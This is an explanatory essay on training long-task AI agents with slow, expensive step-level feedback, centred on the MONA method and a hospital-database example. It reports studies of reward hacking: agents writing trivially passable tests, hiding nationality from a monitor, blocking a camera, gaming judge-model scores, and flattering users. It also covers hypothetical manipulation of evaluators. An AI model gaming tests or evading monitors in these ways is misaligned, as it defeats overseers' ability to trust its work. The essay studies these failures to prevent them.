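# Sources of Slow, High-Effort Feedback for Training AI Agents on Long Tasks

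## Long tasks, rewards and the need to judge single steps

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking many actions and seeing their results. For example, it might run a command, read the output, edit a file and rerun the tests. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt earns a score, and training shifts the model towards the behaviour that scored well. The score usually comes once, at the end of the attempt, which works for short tasks with an answer that a program can check. But on a task of several hundred actions, a single final score gives very little information about which actions helped, and some actions have consequences that nobody sees until long after the attempt ends.

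One remedy is to judge single actions along the way. The evaluator might be an expert who spends an afternoon on one decision, a team that runs a small research project, a prediction market (where people bet on what will happen) or a second AI model that investigates at length. These judgements are expensive and arrive late, so a developer can get only a few of them, whereas the usual training methods rely on huge numbers of cheap scores.

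### Attempt, reward, update

The *policy* is the model's current way of choosing actions. In each round of training, the policy makes a batch of attempts, and software stores a full record of each, called a *trajectory*. A grader gives each trajectory a numerical score, the *reward*. An update then changes the model's weights slightly to make actions from high-reward trajectories more likely and those from low-reward trajectories less likely. The next round starts from the updated policy.

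*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, gives full figures for one such run. Each of the 10,400 updates used 512 answers, 16 to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million graded answers. A program graded them by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running code against test cases. It added a reward for correct formatting but gave none for the quality of the reasoning. Over the run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

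DeepSeek's method compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. The update weights an answer with reward r by its *advantage*:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all 16 answers fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal.

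### One reward for three hundred steps

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to replace its appointment system, and the agent finishes in 300 steps. A step here is one action, or a short block of actions, that an evaluator would judge as a unit. At step 40 the agent picks a database design in which moving an appointment overwrites the original booking. It spends the remaining 260 steps writing the booking pages, copying the old records across and running tests. Everything works on the day of delivery. Some months later the hospital has to report how long its patients waited from the date they first booked, but the system no longer has that date for any patient who rescheduled.

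*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result, and it gets harder as trajectories grow. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, gives the length of a school mathematics problem as 200 to 800 tokens and 3 to 10 reasoning steps. In one experiment on repairing real software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. At the same rate, the hospital job would run to some 600,000 tokens, and a pass-or-fail verdict on it holds at most one bit of information. The verdict holds less when success is rare. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, it holds about 0.08 bits, and 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. Zhang points out that when an attempt fails, a wrong call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

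In principle, repetition solves this. A good choice at step 40 will turn up in successful attempts more often than a bad one, and over enough attempts the effects of everything else average out. But this can take many attempts. If the better database design raised the chance of success from 45% to 55%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 390 attempts with each design (at the conventional 5% significance and 80% power). *Interaction As Intelligence Part2* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which trains agents to do machine-learning research, notes that generating and evaluating one attempt at a long task can take days or even weeks.

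Judging a step also depends on what the agent could have known. Zhang distinguishes decision errors, where the agent had the information and chose badly, from information gaps, where no available action would have supplied it, and from exploratory actions that were sensible even though they led nowhere. If the agent had read the hospital's reporting rules before step 40 and ignored them, the fault would lie at step 40, but if it had never looked for them, the fault may lie at step 12. According to Zhang, most current methods assign credit by results and do not draw these distinctions.

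Much recent work tries to derive step-level signals from the single final reward. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model summarises its own progress and cites the turns it regards as critical. The method then compares the cited actions across successful and failed attempts at the same task and strengthens the update on those turns. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that estimates for a single step are unreliable, because the final result also depends on everything the agent and its environment do afterwards. Its method relies on a step's estimate when the action itself seems to explain the difference in results and shrinks the estimate when later chance seems to explain it. Both methods beat their baselines in experiments. However, Zhang gives a typical length of only 5 to 20 turns for two of *AdaStep*'s three test environments, far fewer than 300.

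In the hospital example, the more basic problem is that the final reward doesn't reflect the bad database design. The new system passes its tests at step 300, so the reward is high and some share of it goes to that design. No way of dividing up the reward can expose the fault, so the information has to come from another source.

### Outcome feedback and step feedback

*Outcome feedback* is a reward that depends on how the task turned out. *Step feedback*, which many papers call process supervision, is a reward for a single step. *Approval* is a form of step feedback in which the evaluator rates how useful the step looks for the future, without having seen its later consequences. For example, a senior database engineer might read the design at step 40, ask what reports the hospital must file, and give the design a low rating. Approval is also the basis of MONA, a training method that does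 not credit earlier actions with later rewards, as its co-author David Lindner explains in an interview with Filan, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*.

Researchers are now close to a consensus that agents should get feedback on individual steps of long tasks. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long-task agents and found that, in both training and evaluation, a single final verdict becomes less informative as the task gets longer, and researchers respond by creating step-level signals. They also warn that if the training and evaluation signals rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress, neither will reveal an error in those assumptions.

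There are also arguments against judging single steps. Outcome feedback based on a checked answer is hard to fake, whereas *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes models that score single steps as more prone to reward hacking, meaning that they give high rewards for behaviour the designers did not want, such as padding an answer. DeepSeek's researchers tried step-level reward models and dropped them for three reasons, given in *DeepSeek-R1*. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define. It was also hard to tell whether an intermediate step was correct, because models labelled steps poorly and human labelling did not scale. Finally, using a trained model to reward steps led to reward hacking, and fixing this meant retraining that model, which took more resources.

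Not all of these objections apply to agents. A tool call or a submitted file gives a fairly natural boundary for a step. Telling good steps from bad ones is if anything harder, since an agent's intermediate actions seldom have a right answer. In Zhang's example, whether a web search was a good idea depends on what it returns. Hours of expert attention might overcome this difficulty. The objection to human labels was their price, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes human step labels as reliable but expensive and hard to scale. Reward hacking is the most serious of the three worries, though DeepSeek's experience was with a learned model that produced scores in bulk. An engineer with half a day to examine one decision can still be fooled, but less easily than such a model.

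### Origins

The idea of rewarding actions for how they look to a careful overseer goes back at least to December 2014, when the researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents". Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano argued that mistakes would be mild, because careless ratings would produce an agent that made little effort rather than one that pursued a wrong goal as hard as it could. The scheme also limits the agent's ability, since it acts only on what looks good both to it and to the overseer. In chess, for example, it would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, even if they are not.

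Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Christiano co-wrote, illustrated the practical problem with an office-cleaning robot. The designers want to maximise how happy the user would be after spending a few hours examining the result in detail. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the designers use quick substitutes, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot learns to sweep the mess under the rug. The paper proposed combining a few thorough evaluations with frequent quick ones, and suggested a first experiment in which a learner is shown its reward on a random 10% of attempts.

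The early experiments that made step feedback well known used mathematics. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had annotators mark the first major mistake in solutions to school word problems. Step and outcome feedback led to similar rates of wrong final answers. But when the final answer was right, models trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers still had a mistake in their working at least 12.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the best step-graded method. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 human labels on single steps and used them to train a model to pick the best of many candidate solutions. Its choices were correct for 78.2% of a set of 500 competition-style problems. On newer science and mathematics exams, its choices were correct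 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a selector trained on outcomes. They did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions.

The model that DeepSeek trained with outcome rewards alone later scored 95.9% on the same 500 problems, without any search over candidates. The underlying models differ too much for a fair comparison of the two kinds of feedback. Still, the result removed much of the reason to grade individual steps wherever a program can check the answer, though the hospital's database has no answer key to check against.

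### Cost, latency and accuracy

Three measures describe a source of judgements. *Cost* is what one judgement takes in money or working hours. *Latency* is the time between a step and the arrival of its judgement. *Accuracy* is how often the verdict matches what full knowledge of the consequences would show. Accuracy is hard to measure, because for a choice like the one at step 40 the full consequences are known only months later or never. Researchers therefore often report the agreement rate, which is how often two evaluators reach the same verdict on the same work. Agreement can be low even on material as simple as primary-school arithmetic, which the raters were judging in the study by Uesato and colleagues. The study's 3.8% error figure is an average over raters. It falls to 0.5% when counting only the mistakes that both raters saw, and rises to 7.1% when counting those that either rater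 saw. Two evaluators can also agree because they both miss the same mistake.

Delay matters less in training than in live operation. In training, the agent builds the hospital's system in a sandbox, on copies of the records, and no patient depends on it. The trajectory is stored, so if an engineer judges step 40 on Thursday for an attempt that ended on Monday, the update can still use the verdict, though the verdict will be less useful if the policy has changed a good deal since then. In live operation, the agent has to wait for the verdict or go on without it. One hour of review before each of 300 steps would add 300 hours, more than seven working weeks. If the agent goes on without review, it could convert the real records before anyone objects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* pointed out in 2016 that an agent may act too often or too fast for people to check, and that it needs something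 safe to do while it waits.

Latency is the delay before a judgement arrives, while *throughput* is the number of judgements a given budget buys in a given time. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research drew this distinction in a post, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024). An evaluation process can fail because its throughput is too low or its latency is too high. A thousand forecasts that all resolve in six months have high throughput but also high latency. A specialist who replies within twenty minutes but has only two free hours a week has low latency but also low throughput. Hiring more reviewers raises throughput, if the money and people are available, but doesn't shorten a review that takes one person three days. Throughput will often limit training more than latency does, though Shlegeris notes that training which continually updates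 the policy works worse as judgements get later.

### Price as the usual obstacle

The same post's main argument concerns *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to assess an AI system's actions that still work when the system is very capable. Shlegeris thinks the more central case is a mundane one in which people could understand any single action if they investigated for long enough, but the AI takes too many actions for anyone to afford that much investigation of each. Discussions of the subject tend to imagine instead an AI whose actions no human could understand. In the mundane case, a developer has to set a budget per action, which determines how subtle a problem the review can catch. On this view, better oversight methods achieve higher quality with the same amount of human time.

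The hospital example fits this description. A competent database engineer could probably find the flaw at step 40 in half a day. At that rate, judging all 300 steps of one attempt would take about 1,200 hours. Judging a group of 16 attempts, the size DeepSeek used, would take one person roughly ten years. An engineer could judge any single step, but there isn't time to judge them all, so someone has to decide which steps to spend the time on.

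Shlegeris gives two reasons to think this case is typical. First, the budget for one action will always be a tiny part of the budget for the whole project, so there will be many actions that a quick look can't settle but a larger budget could. Second, he thinks much of the risk comes from early powerful models that are not far ahead of the people who check them. He also suggests that if larger models learn more from each example, the best training strategy may be to collect far fewer judgements than developers do today and spend far more on each. He offered this as a research question, and the post contains no experiment. A reader pointed him to one paper in which larger models did learn from fewer examples, though in a setting with several interacting agents.

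Another reader asked what it would mean to understand a single action, given that a left turn in a maze makes sense only as part of a route. The replies used code review as an example. A reviewer can read the proposed change, the tests and the agent's whole trajectory, and only has to judge how good the work is, not what the best work would have been. That answer is reasonable, but it means each judgement takes more work, because an engineer assessing step 40 must first read the previous 39 steps.

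Shlegeris concedes one limit to this claim. Some actions are so subtle that checking one would use up the whole project's budget, and for those there is no practical difference between "too expensive" and "impossible". Such actions may be common in a field where the agent outperforms every available reviewer. Another limit is that some of the relevant facts emerge only later, and more money does little to change that. If the health authority introduces its waiting-time report only after the system is delivered, no review of the design at step 40 could have identified the conflict for certain. An evaluator could at most have estimated how likely a hospital is to need its old booking dates.

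## What an evaluator may know when judging a step

An engineer who reviews step 40 after the attempt has ended can read everything the agent did later, including the test results at step 300. Many recent training methods give their evaluators at least some of this later information. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a judge model (an AI model that acts as evaluator) scores each action after reading the environment's response. The reward for the step is the average of several such scores plus the outcome reward for the whole attempt. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes CriticSearch, a method for training web-search agents in which the judge model scores every turn in hindsight, using the complete trajectory and the correct answer.

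More information often leads to better judgements, but the agent has had 260 steps in which to shape what the engineer sees. Suppose that at step 60 it writes the acceptance tests itself and leaves out any test in which a patient reschedules, and at step 300 every test passes. An engineer who knows this may well rate step 60 highly because it led to a clean result, and training will then strengthen the habit of writing tests with convenient gaps. If the engineer sees the tests but not the later success, that reason for a high rating is gone.

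In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define multi-step reward hacking as earning a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. The paper proposes a training method that removes the incentive for multi-step hacks even if the evaluator could never recognise one. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain in a blog post, also titled *MONA*, that the method assumes single actions are easier to evaluate than long trajectories and single-step hacks are usually less dangerous. A single step leaves the agent less room to tamper with the evaluation or to reach a situation that no human has seen before.

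### Training one step at a time

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training looks one step ahead, and the evaluator looks much further. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step t that maximises the expected value of

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r(T)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because of this sum, an action that earns no reward itself still gets credit for the later rewards it makes possible. This is how agents learn to take preparatory steps, and they can learn to prepare a hack in the same way.

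Myopic (short-sighted) training keeps only the first term and maximises r(t). In the hospital job, step 40 earns no immediate reward whichever design the agent picks, so myopic training alone would teach it nothing about choosing databases. MONA therefore adds approval and maximises

r_I(t) + r_A(t)

where r_I(t) is the immediate reward and r_A(t) is the approval.

Suppose, for example, that passing the final tests earns 10 points. The design that overwrites old bookings is simpler and passes 95% of the time, while the design that keeps them passes 85% of the time. The engineer rates the overwriting design at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. If training adds up all the rewards (with γ = 1), the overwriting design has an expected total reward of 0.2 + 9.5 = 9.7 and the better design 0.8 + 8.5 = 9.3, so the agent learns to overwrite bookings despite the engineer's rating. Under MONA, training at step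 40 compares only the ratings of 0.2 and 0.8, so the agent learns to keep old bookings.

Step feedback alone is therefore not enough. Rohin Shah, the senior author, points out in the comments on the post by Farquhar and colleagues that a developer can reward every step and still credit earlier actions for later rewards. Lindner told Filan that "process supervision" in the training of reasoning models now usually means this. To implement MONA, the researchers let the agent complete its attempt, then cut the trajectory into one-step pieces, add the approval to each piece and run the usual update on them.

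Farquhar and colleagues also use a diagram of which quantities influence which to prove that MONA narrows an agent's incentives. Under ordinary training, an agent choosing an action has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas under MONA its incentive covers only the current step's state and rewards. Those rewards include the approval, so the agent still has reason to make a step look better than it is, but no longer has reason to use one step to arrange a high rating for a later one.

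The protection holds only if the approval does not depend on later consequences, which also rules out step scores that software computes from final outcomes. The evaluator may still read the agent's own explanation of the step, consult a judge model or spend thousands of hours on research. Shah would make one exception for agents that operate a computer, letting the evaluator see the immediate result of an action, such as the page a click opened, because this seems safe and prevents silly mistakes.

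### Six ways of building approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Methods further down the list make the approval depend more on what the agent achieves. Here is how each would work at step 40 of the hospital job.

1. The engineer imagines finishing the system herself and asks whether this design would help her. She marks the overwriting design down if she expects to need the old dates. She also marks down a sound design that she couldn't build on, so the agent learns only steps that she could make use of.
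2. The engineer estimates how useful the design is if the agent carries on from here, without seeing what the agent does next. An unfamiliar design can now score well, provided she understands why it would help. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments.
3. The engineer hands the prediction to a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market. A team might look up the hospital's reporting duties. But traders who bet on whether the system will pass its tests would favour the overwriting design, and the market price wouldn't tell the engineer about the missing dates.
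4. The engineer takes over at step 41 and finishes the job herself, in a realistic simulator or the real environment, and the reward she achieves becomes the approval. If her system passes the tests, the overwriting design scores well. The agent also gains by leaving hints in its design that nudge her towards an easy pass.
5. The agent finishes the job in a simulator, and the engineer judges the consequences. The incentives are now close to those of ordinary training. The remaining benefit is that the agent can't learn to exploit anything in the real hospital that the simulator leaves out.
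6. The agent finishes the job in the real environment, and the engineer calculates the approval from the final reward exactly as ordinary training would. This is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name, and it gives no protection.

The researchers left testing this ordering in a realistic setting to later work. Filan suggested to Lindner that the risk is greatest when the evaluator has partial foresight. An engineer who can't tell whether the tests will pass gives the overwriting design no extra credit, and one who foresees both the pass and the lost dates marks it down. The risk comes from an engineer who foresees the pass but not the lost dates. Lindner agreed, though he thought such evaluators would be uncommon outside cases like prediction markets. The hospital example gives some reason to doubt that, since predicting that a simple design will pass a known set of tests is much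 easier than thinking of a report that nobody has mentioned.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments designed to make multi-step hacking easy to provoke and measure. In each main comparison, both methods received the same feedback, so they differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

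The first environment resembles the case of the hospital agent that writes its own acceptance tests. The agent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a short Python problem and wrote ten test cases for it. A fixed model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote the program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. Because the agent was already good at such problems, the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

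Across ten training runs, ordinary training produced agents that did very well on their own tests and badly on a separate set of thorough ones. They had learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Lindner gives the example of a counting problem where the tests supply only an empty list, so a program that always returns zero passes. MONA agents earned less reward during training but did better on the thorough tests, even though they also came across the hacking strategy while exploring.

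Filan asked Lindner why this worked, since trivial tests are correct and an evaluator who checks only correctness would give them full marks, leaving MONA no reason to prefer better ones. Lindner replied that the rating model probably gave thorough tests slightly higher marks despite its instructions, and that the team had not tried an evaluator without this preference. He considers the preference realistic, since a person who can't judge a test suite properly would still find ten near-identical tests odd. Still, this means MONA needs an evaluator that at least slightly prefers the honest step.

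In the loan environment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept the application using only the rewritten text. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitoring model penalised any reference to nationality in the rewritten text.

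Agents under ordinary training scored above 0.4 and received almost no penalties. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, these agents' scores fell sharply, so their decisions depended on nationality and the monitor had missed the information. MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. MONA never rewarded the first step for being informative, but Lindner thinks the agent coped anyway because the applications were short enough to repeat almost in full. With long applications and a limit on the summary, he would expect performance to drop unless the evaluator also rated how much useful information the summary kept.

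The third environment is a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns one point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each move that doesn't push one in. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in. An agent can cheat by pushing one box in front of the camera and then putting both in the hole. The researchers based approval on how much reward a well-behaved expert, who pushes in only one box, could still expect after each move. Blocking the camera doesn't help such an expert, so the agent gets no approval for doing it.

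The grid is simple enough that the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the training looks, from 1 to the full 50. At one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. As the horizon grew, it began to block the camera from positions where the trick took few moves, and with a long enough horizon it always blocked the camera. The researchers also started training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed the habit in about as many training steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the task. Without this test, the other results could have arisen simply because the MONA agent seldom stumbled on the trick.

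### Noisy, learned and played-out approval

Real evaluators make mistakes, so Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval in the camera grid. With large errors and a one-step horizon, the agent often failed at the task. A somewhat longer horizon fixed this before the agent started hacking. Lindner describes the safe range of horizons as roughly 5 to 15 steps. The range narrows as the errors grow, because the agent must look further ahead to make up for a poor evaluator, while the camera trick takes the same number of moves. He was surprised how little the errors hurt. Very noisy approval did lead to more hacking than no approval at all, but an agent without approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task.

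Lindner expects systematic bias to be a more serious problem than random error. Averaging ten engineers' ratings of the overwriting design would cancel most of their independent errors, but it would not correct a mistake that all ten make because none of them has ever had to file a waiting-time report. Whether ordinary human biases ever favour preparations for a hack is an open question.

The researchers got a much worse result when they let the approval depend on consequences. In the loan task, they had a frozen model decide on the agent's rewritten application and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the rewriting. Because the model was frozen, the agent could not coordinate with its future self. It learned to influence the frozen model instead, and nationality again affected the decisions. The hack returned through the approval even though training was still one-step.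 Much the same would happen if the engineer judged step 40 by having a copy of the agent finish the hospital system and looking at the test results.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took up the question of approval that a model has to learn. Heath first confirmed the original contrast from data that the MONA team had released:

| Training in the camera grid | Blocks the camera | Behaves as intended |
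|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

For the last row, Heath replaced the exact approval with two simple classifiers trained on sampled moves. One estimated the probability of intended behaviour and the other estimated the probability of hacking, and the approval was the difference between them. The best version used 512 examples.

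The 11.9% figure is weak evidence about learned approval in general, because Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of the runs used a single random seed. Heath points out that the agent may have avoided hacking only because it had learned too little to do anything. With longer training, it might become competent or start hacking. The experiment also departs from the original idea, because one of Heath's classifiers learned to recognise the hack, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can. The experiment does show that the 99.9% result depended heavily on an approval signal calculated from a perfect expert, which no developer will have for a hospital database.

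### The case for hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the opposite. It studies AI consultants. When users rate advice immediately, training rewards the consultant for sounding helpful. For example, a shopper might give top marks to an assistant that says a television has every feature she wants, then find out at home that it doesn't. Liang and colleagues therefore show evaluators a simulated future before they rate the advice. In three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings served users' interests significantly better than training on immediate ratings, and users remained highly satisfied. The researchers note that one simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages and long chains of cause and effect.

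Farquhar and colleagues reply that using hindsight to address flattery, a single-step problem, risks introducing multi-step problems, and they cite their own loan result with the frozen model as an example. For very capable future systems, they think it is safer to have evaluators judge with foresight alone and to address flattery in other ways, such as giving evaluators better tools.

Each side has evidence for its own setting. In the shopping case, the later disappointment comes from the television, and the assistant can do little to disguise it. In the loan case, the agent had an undesired way to influence the result that served as approval. The hospital job has features of both. A simulation of the system's first year in use, including the reports the hospital must file, would expose the fault at step 40 better than most engineers could predict it, but the agent's own test results would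 hide it. So hindsight is most useful when the agent has little control over what the evaluator will see, which gets harder to arrange as the agent does more of the remaining work itself. Lindner sees some benefit even in an imperfect simulator, because an evaluator who sees in advance how a plan would win approval may become suspicious, whereas one who rates only the end result has already been persuaded.

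### Objections to short-sighted training

The researcher Richard Ngo set out a case against myopic training in 2020, when it was still a loose family of proposals. One of his objections was that it makes the evaluator's job harder. People giving outcome feedback only have to recognise a good result, and the agent works out which actions led to it, whereas people giving approval have to predict how each action will help. Ngo thought this would be a severe handicap for tasks where the agent is supposed to find strategies that its evaluators don't know.

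He also argued that a short training horizon gives no safety by itself. If the evaluator predicted future rewards perfectly, an agent maximising approval one step at a time would behave just like an agent under ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this and take it as a sign that MONA can in principle reach the best possible performance. Any safety therefore has to come from what the evaluator does not predict, or predicts and refuses to reward.

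Ngo's best-known example, which Filan put to Lindner, is an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To rate the opening paragraph, the evaluator must imagine the rest of the book. If the imagined book persuades the evaluator, or just seems likely to sell, the evaluator rates the opening highly. Training then rewards a long-term plan to manipulate, even though each rating covers only one paragraph.

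Lindner accepts that such an agent could get the highest possible score under MONA, but argues that training is unlikely to produce one. Training changes a policy gradually, so an agent that isn't already scheming would learn the manipulative plan only if each small change towards it earned more approval than an honest alternative. The early stages of a hack usually look odd, so they should earn less approval.

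Filan offered a counterexample in which an agent that designs chemicals happens to find one that would make the evaluator slightly woozy and cheerful. The evaluator imagines being pleased with it, and so approves. A slightly stronger chemical then earns slightly more approval, so the agent is rewarded for each step in the wrong direction. Lindner had no rebuttal to the example itself. He described it as a case where the outcome leaks into the approval, and later in the conversation he said that the team had no general method for preventing such leaks. They disagree about how often an evaluator will find the next step towards a hack attractive, and experiments in three small environments can't settle that.

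Another worry is that an agent might plan ahead regardless of what its training rewards. Farquhar and colleagues attribute much of their caution about this to discussion of Ngo's arguments. An agent with its own goals could work out which step would commit its later selves to a course it prefers, and take it. MONA gives the agent no incentive to do this, but doesn't prevent it.

A reader of the post asked whether this kind of training would just produce actions that please the evaluator and accomplish nothing. Shah answered with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive evaluator might approve a click on "Menu" instead of "Book", but at the next step the evaluator can see where the agent is and will approve going back. The agent is inefficient but still gets the table. This works for mistakes that are immediately visible and easy to undo, but an agent that overwrites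 the original booking dates can't recover by going back a step.

### What it costs in performance

Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than ordinary training, which maximises that reward directly. When the reward is measured accurately, this means the agent performs worse. Their example is Move 37, a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder until it proved brilliant. An agent trained on human experts' approval would have had great difficulty learning it.

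Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example is weaker than it looks, since commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Some of the new openings from Go programs are harder to judge, because a human sees the point only after playing about ten moves ahead. Filan proposed training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass its evaluator. There is some reason to think it could. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would achieve after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and so at least as well as an agent that imitates the expert. Lindner finds it far easier to recognise a good research proposal than to come up with one, and expects this gap to let an agent surpass the people who rate it.

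In early 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of that time, which they thought could do only limited harm, and recommended improving monitoring first. They thought MONA would be useful sooner in special cases where a developer can't accept even a low rate of disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

MONA also doesn't stop an agent from gaming the step judgements. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes this happening with video-editing agents trained on a combination of step scores from a judge model and an outcome reward. After the thirtieth update, the step scores kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agents kept gathering evidence with their tools, which the judge model scored highly, and often stopped before committing to a finished result. The researchers reduced the problem by fading out the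 step scores between updates 20 and 30 and relying on the outcome reward from then on. This is the reverse of MONA's remedy, and it makes sense where the outcome reward is trustworthy, but the hospital's final tests should not be trusted.

### How long a step should be

If a step is too long, the agent can complete a whole hack within it, which MONA does not prevent, but if it is too short, the evaluator has to supply nearly all the foresight and make many more judgements. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the longest step that people can evaluate accurately, provided it is safely shorter than the agent would need to do unacceptable harm. Lindner would set the limit by working out how an agent might cause harm in a given time and by testing how well evaluators judge steps of different lengths. In his example, a research agent works for an hour before someone judges its approach, where ordinary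 training might let it work for a day. Shah suggests that a step for an agent using a computer could contain about a hundred clicks.

A developer can also keep the steps short and train the agent to look a few steps ahead, adding up the immediate rewards over those steps and using approval for everything beyond them. In the camera grid, looking ahead usually made the agent more capable but also brought it closer to hacking. When the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons became safe. They note that in practice nobody knows the length of the shortest hack, so developers have to estimate it cautiously.

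A longer horizon doesn't guarantee better results. The researchers give a small example with two paths. The first gives rewards of +1, −10 and +100 over three steps, and the second gives −1, +10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead correctly takes the first path, for a total of 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with +9, takes the second path and ends with −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead chooses correctly again. For similar reasons, the researchers could not prove that a short horizon rules out every hack longer than that horizon, because the opening moves of a hack may happen to earn high rewards on their own.

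In the hospital job, treating every ten actions as one step would cut the number of judgements from 300 to 30. At half a day per judgement, the engineer's time would fall from 1,200 hours to 120, although a block of ten actions takes longer to check than a single action. Blocks can vary in size. The engineer can judge ten routine edits to the booking pages together, but should judge the choice of database design separately, before the agent copies any records into the database.

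## Review by human experts

Suppose the developer sends the database design at step 40 to an engineer and pays her for half a day. She can see the hospital's request, the record of steps 1 to 39, the files as they stood at that point, the proposed design and the agent's explanation of it. For her verdict to count as approval, the developer must withhold steps 41 to 300 and the results of the final tests.

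Reading all of this could take the whole half-day. The software-repair agents in Zhang's survey produced about 2,000 tokens per turn, so 39 steps would produce roughly 80,000 tokens, or 60,000 words, which takes more than four hours to read at 240 words a minute. An engineer can skim much of it, since it is program output, and she could work from a summary. But if the agent wrote the summary, she will see the job as the agent describes it, so it is safer to start from the hospital's own documents and the files.

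She then tries the design out by entering a test booking and moving it to another day, and finds that the database no longer contains the first date. Whether this matters depends on which reports the hospital has to file, so she looks those up. She also checks whether the agent had read the reporting rules and, if it hadn't, flags the earlier step at which it should have.

### Scores, comparisons, rubrics and critiques

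The engineer can send back a score, say 0.2 out of 1, and training can use it directly as the approval for step 40. A score shows how bad the step is, but people use scales differently, so a colleague with the same opinion might have written 0.4. If different people rate different attempts, the agent is partly trained on differences between the raters.

The developer can avoid this by asking for a comparison. The developer restores the files to their state after step 39, has the agent propose a second design and asks the engineer which is better. If the better design gets a reward of 1 and the other 0, DeepSeek's formula gives them advantages of +1 and −1. However, a comparison provides at most one bit of information and cannot show that both designs are bad. If both overwrite the old dates, training will still reinforce one.

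A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria, and the engineer marks each one separately. Suppose the rubric gives 5 points for keeping the history of each booking, 3 for preventing double bookings and 2 for being simple to maintain. The overwriting design earns 5 of the 10 points, for a reward of 0.5. A more complicated design that keeps the history earns 8, for a reward of 0.8. The marks show where a design failed, and the developer can reuse the rubric on every later attempt. But if the rubric omitted booking history, the overwriting design would score 5 out of 5 and the better one 3 out of 5.

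Rubrics have become a large part of the work that AI companies buy from experts. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers. It explains that a program can check whether code runs, but no objective test shows whether a financial analysis or advertisement is good, so the companies pay professionals to write detailed criteria. Some workers write rubrics, some grade the rubrics, and some use them to judge a chatbot's answers.

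The engineer might also write a critique: "Moving an appointment deletes the original booking date, which the hospital needs for its waiting-time report. Store each change as a new row." This gives the fault, the reason and a fix, which is far more information than a score contains. But a training update needs numbers or examples, so the critique has to be converted into one of these first. For instance, the agent could redo the step using the critique and then train on the improved version.

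### GDPval

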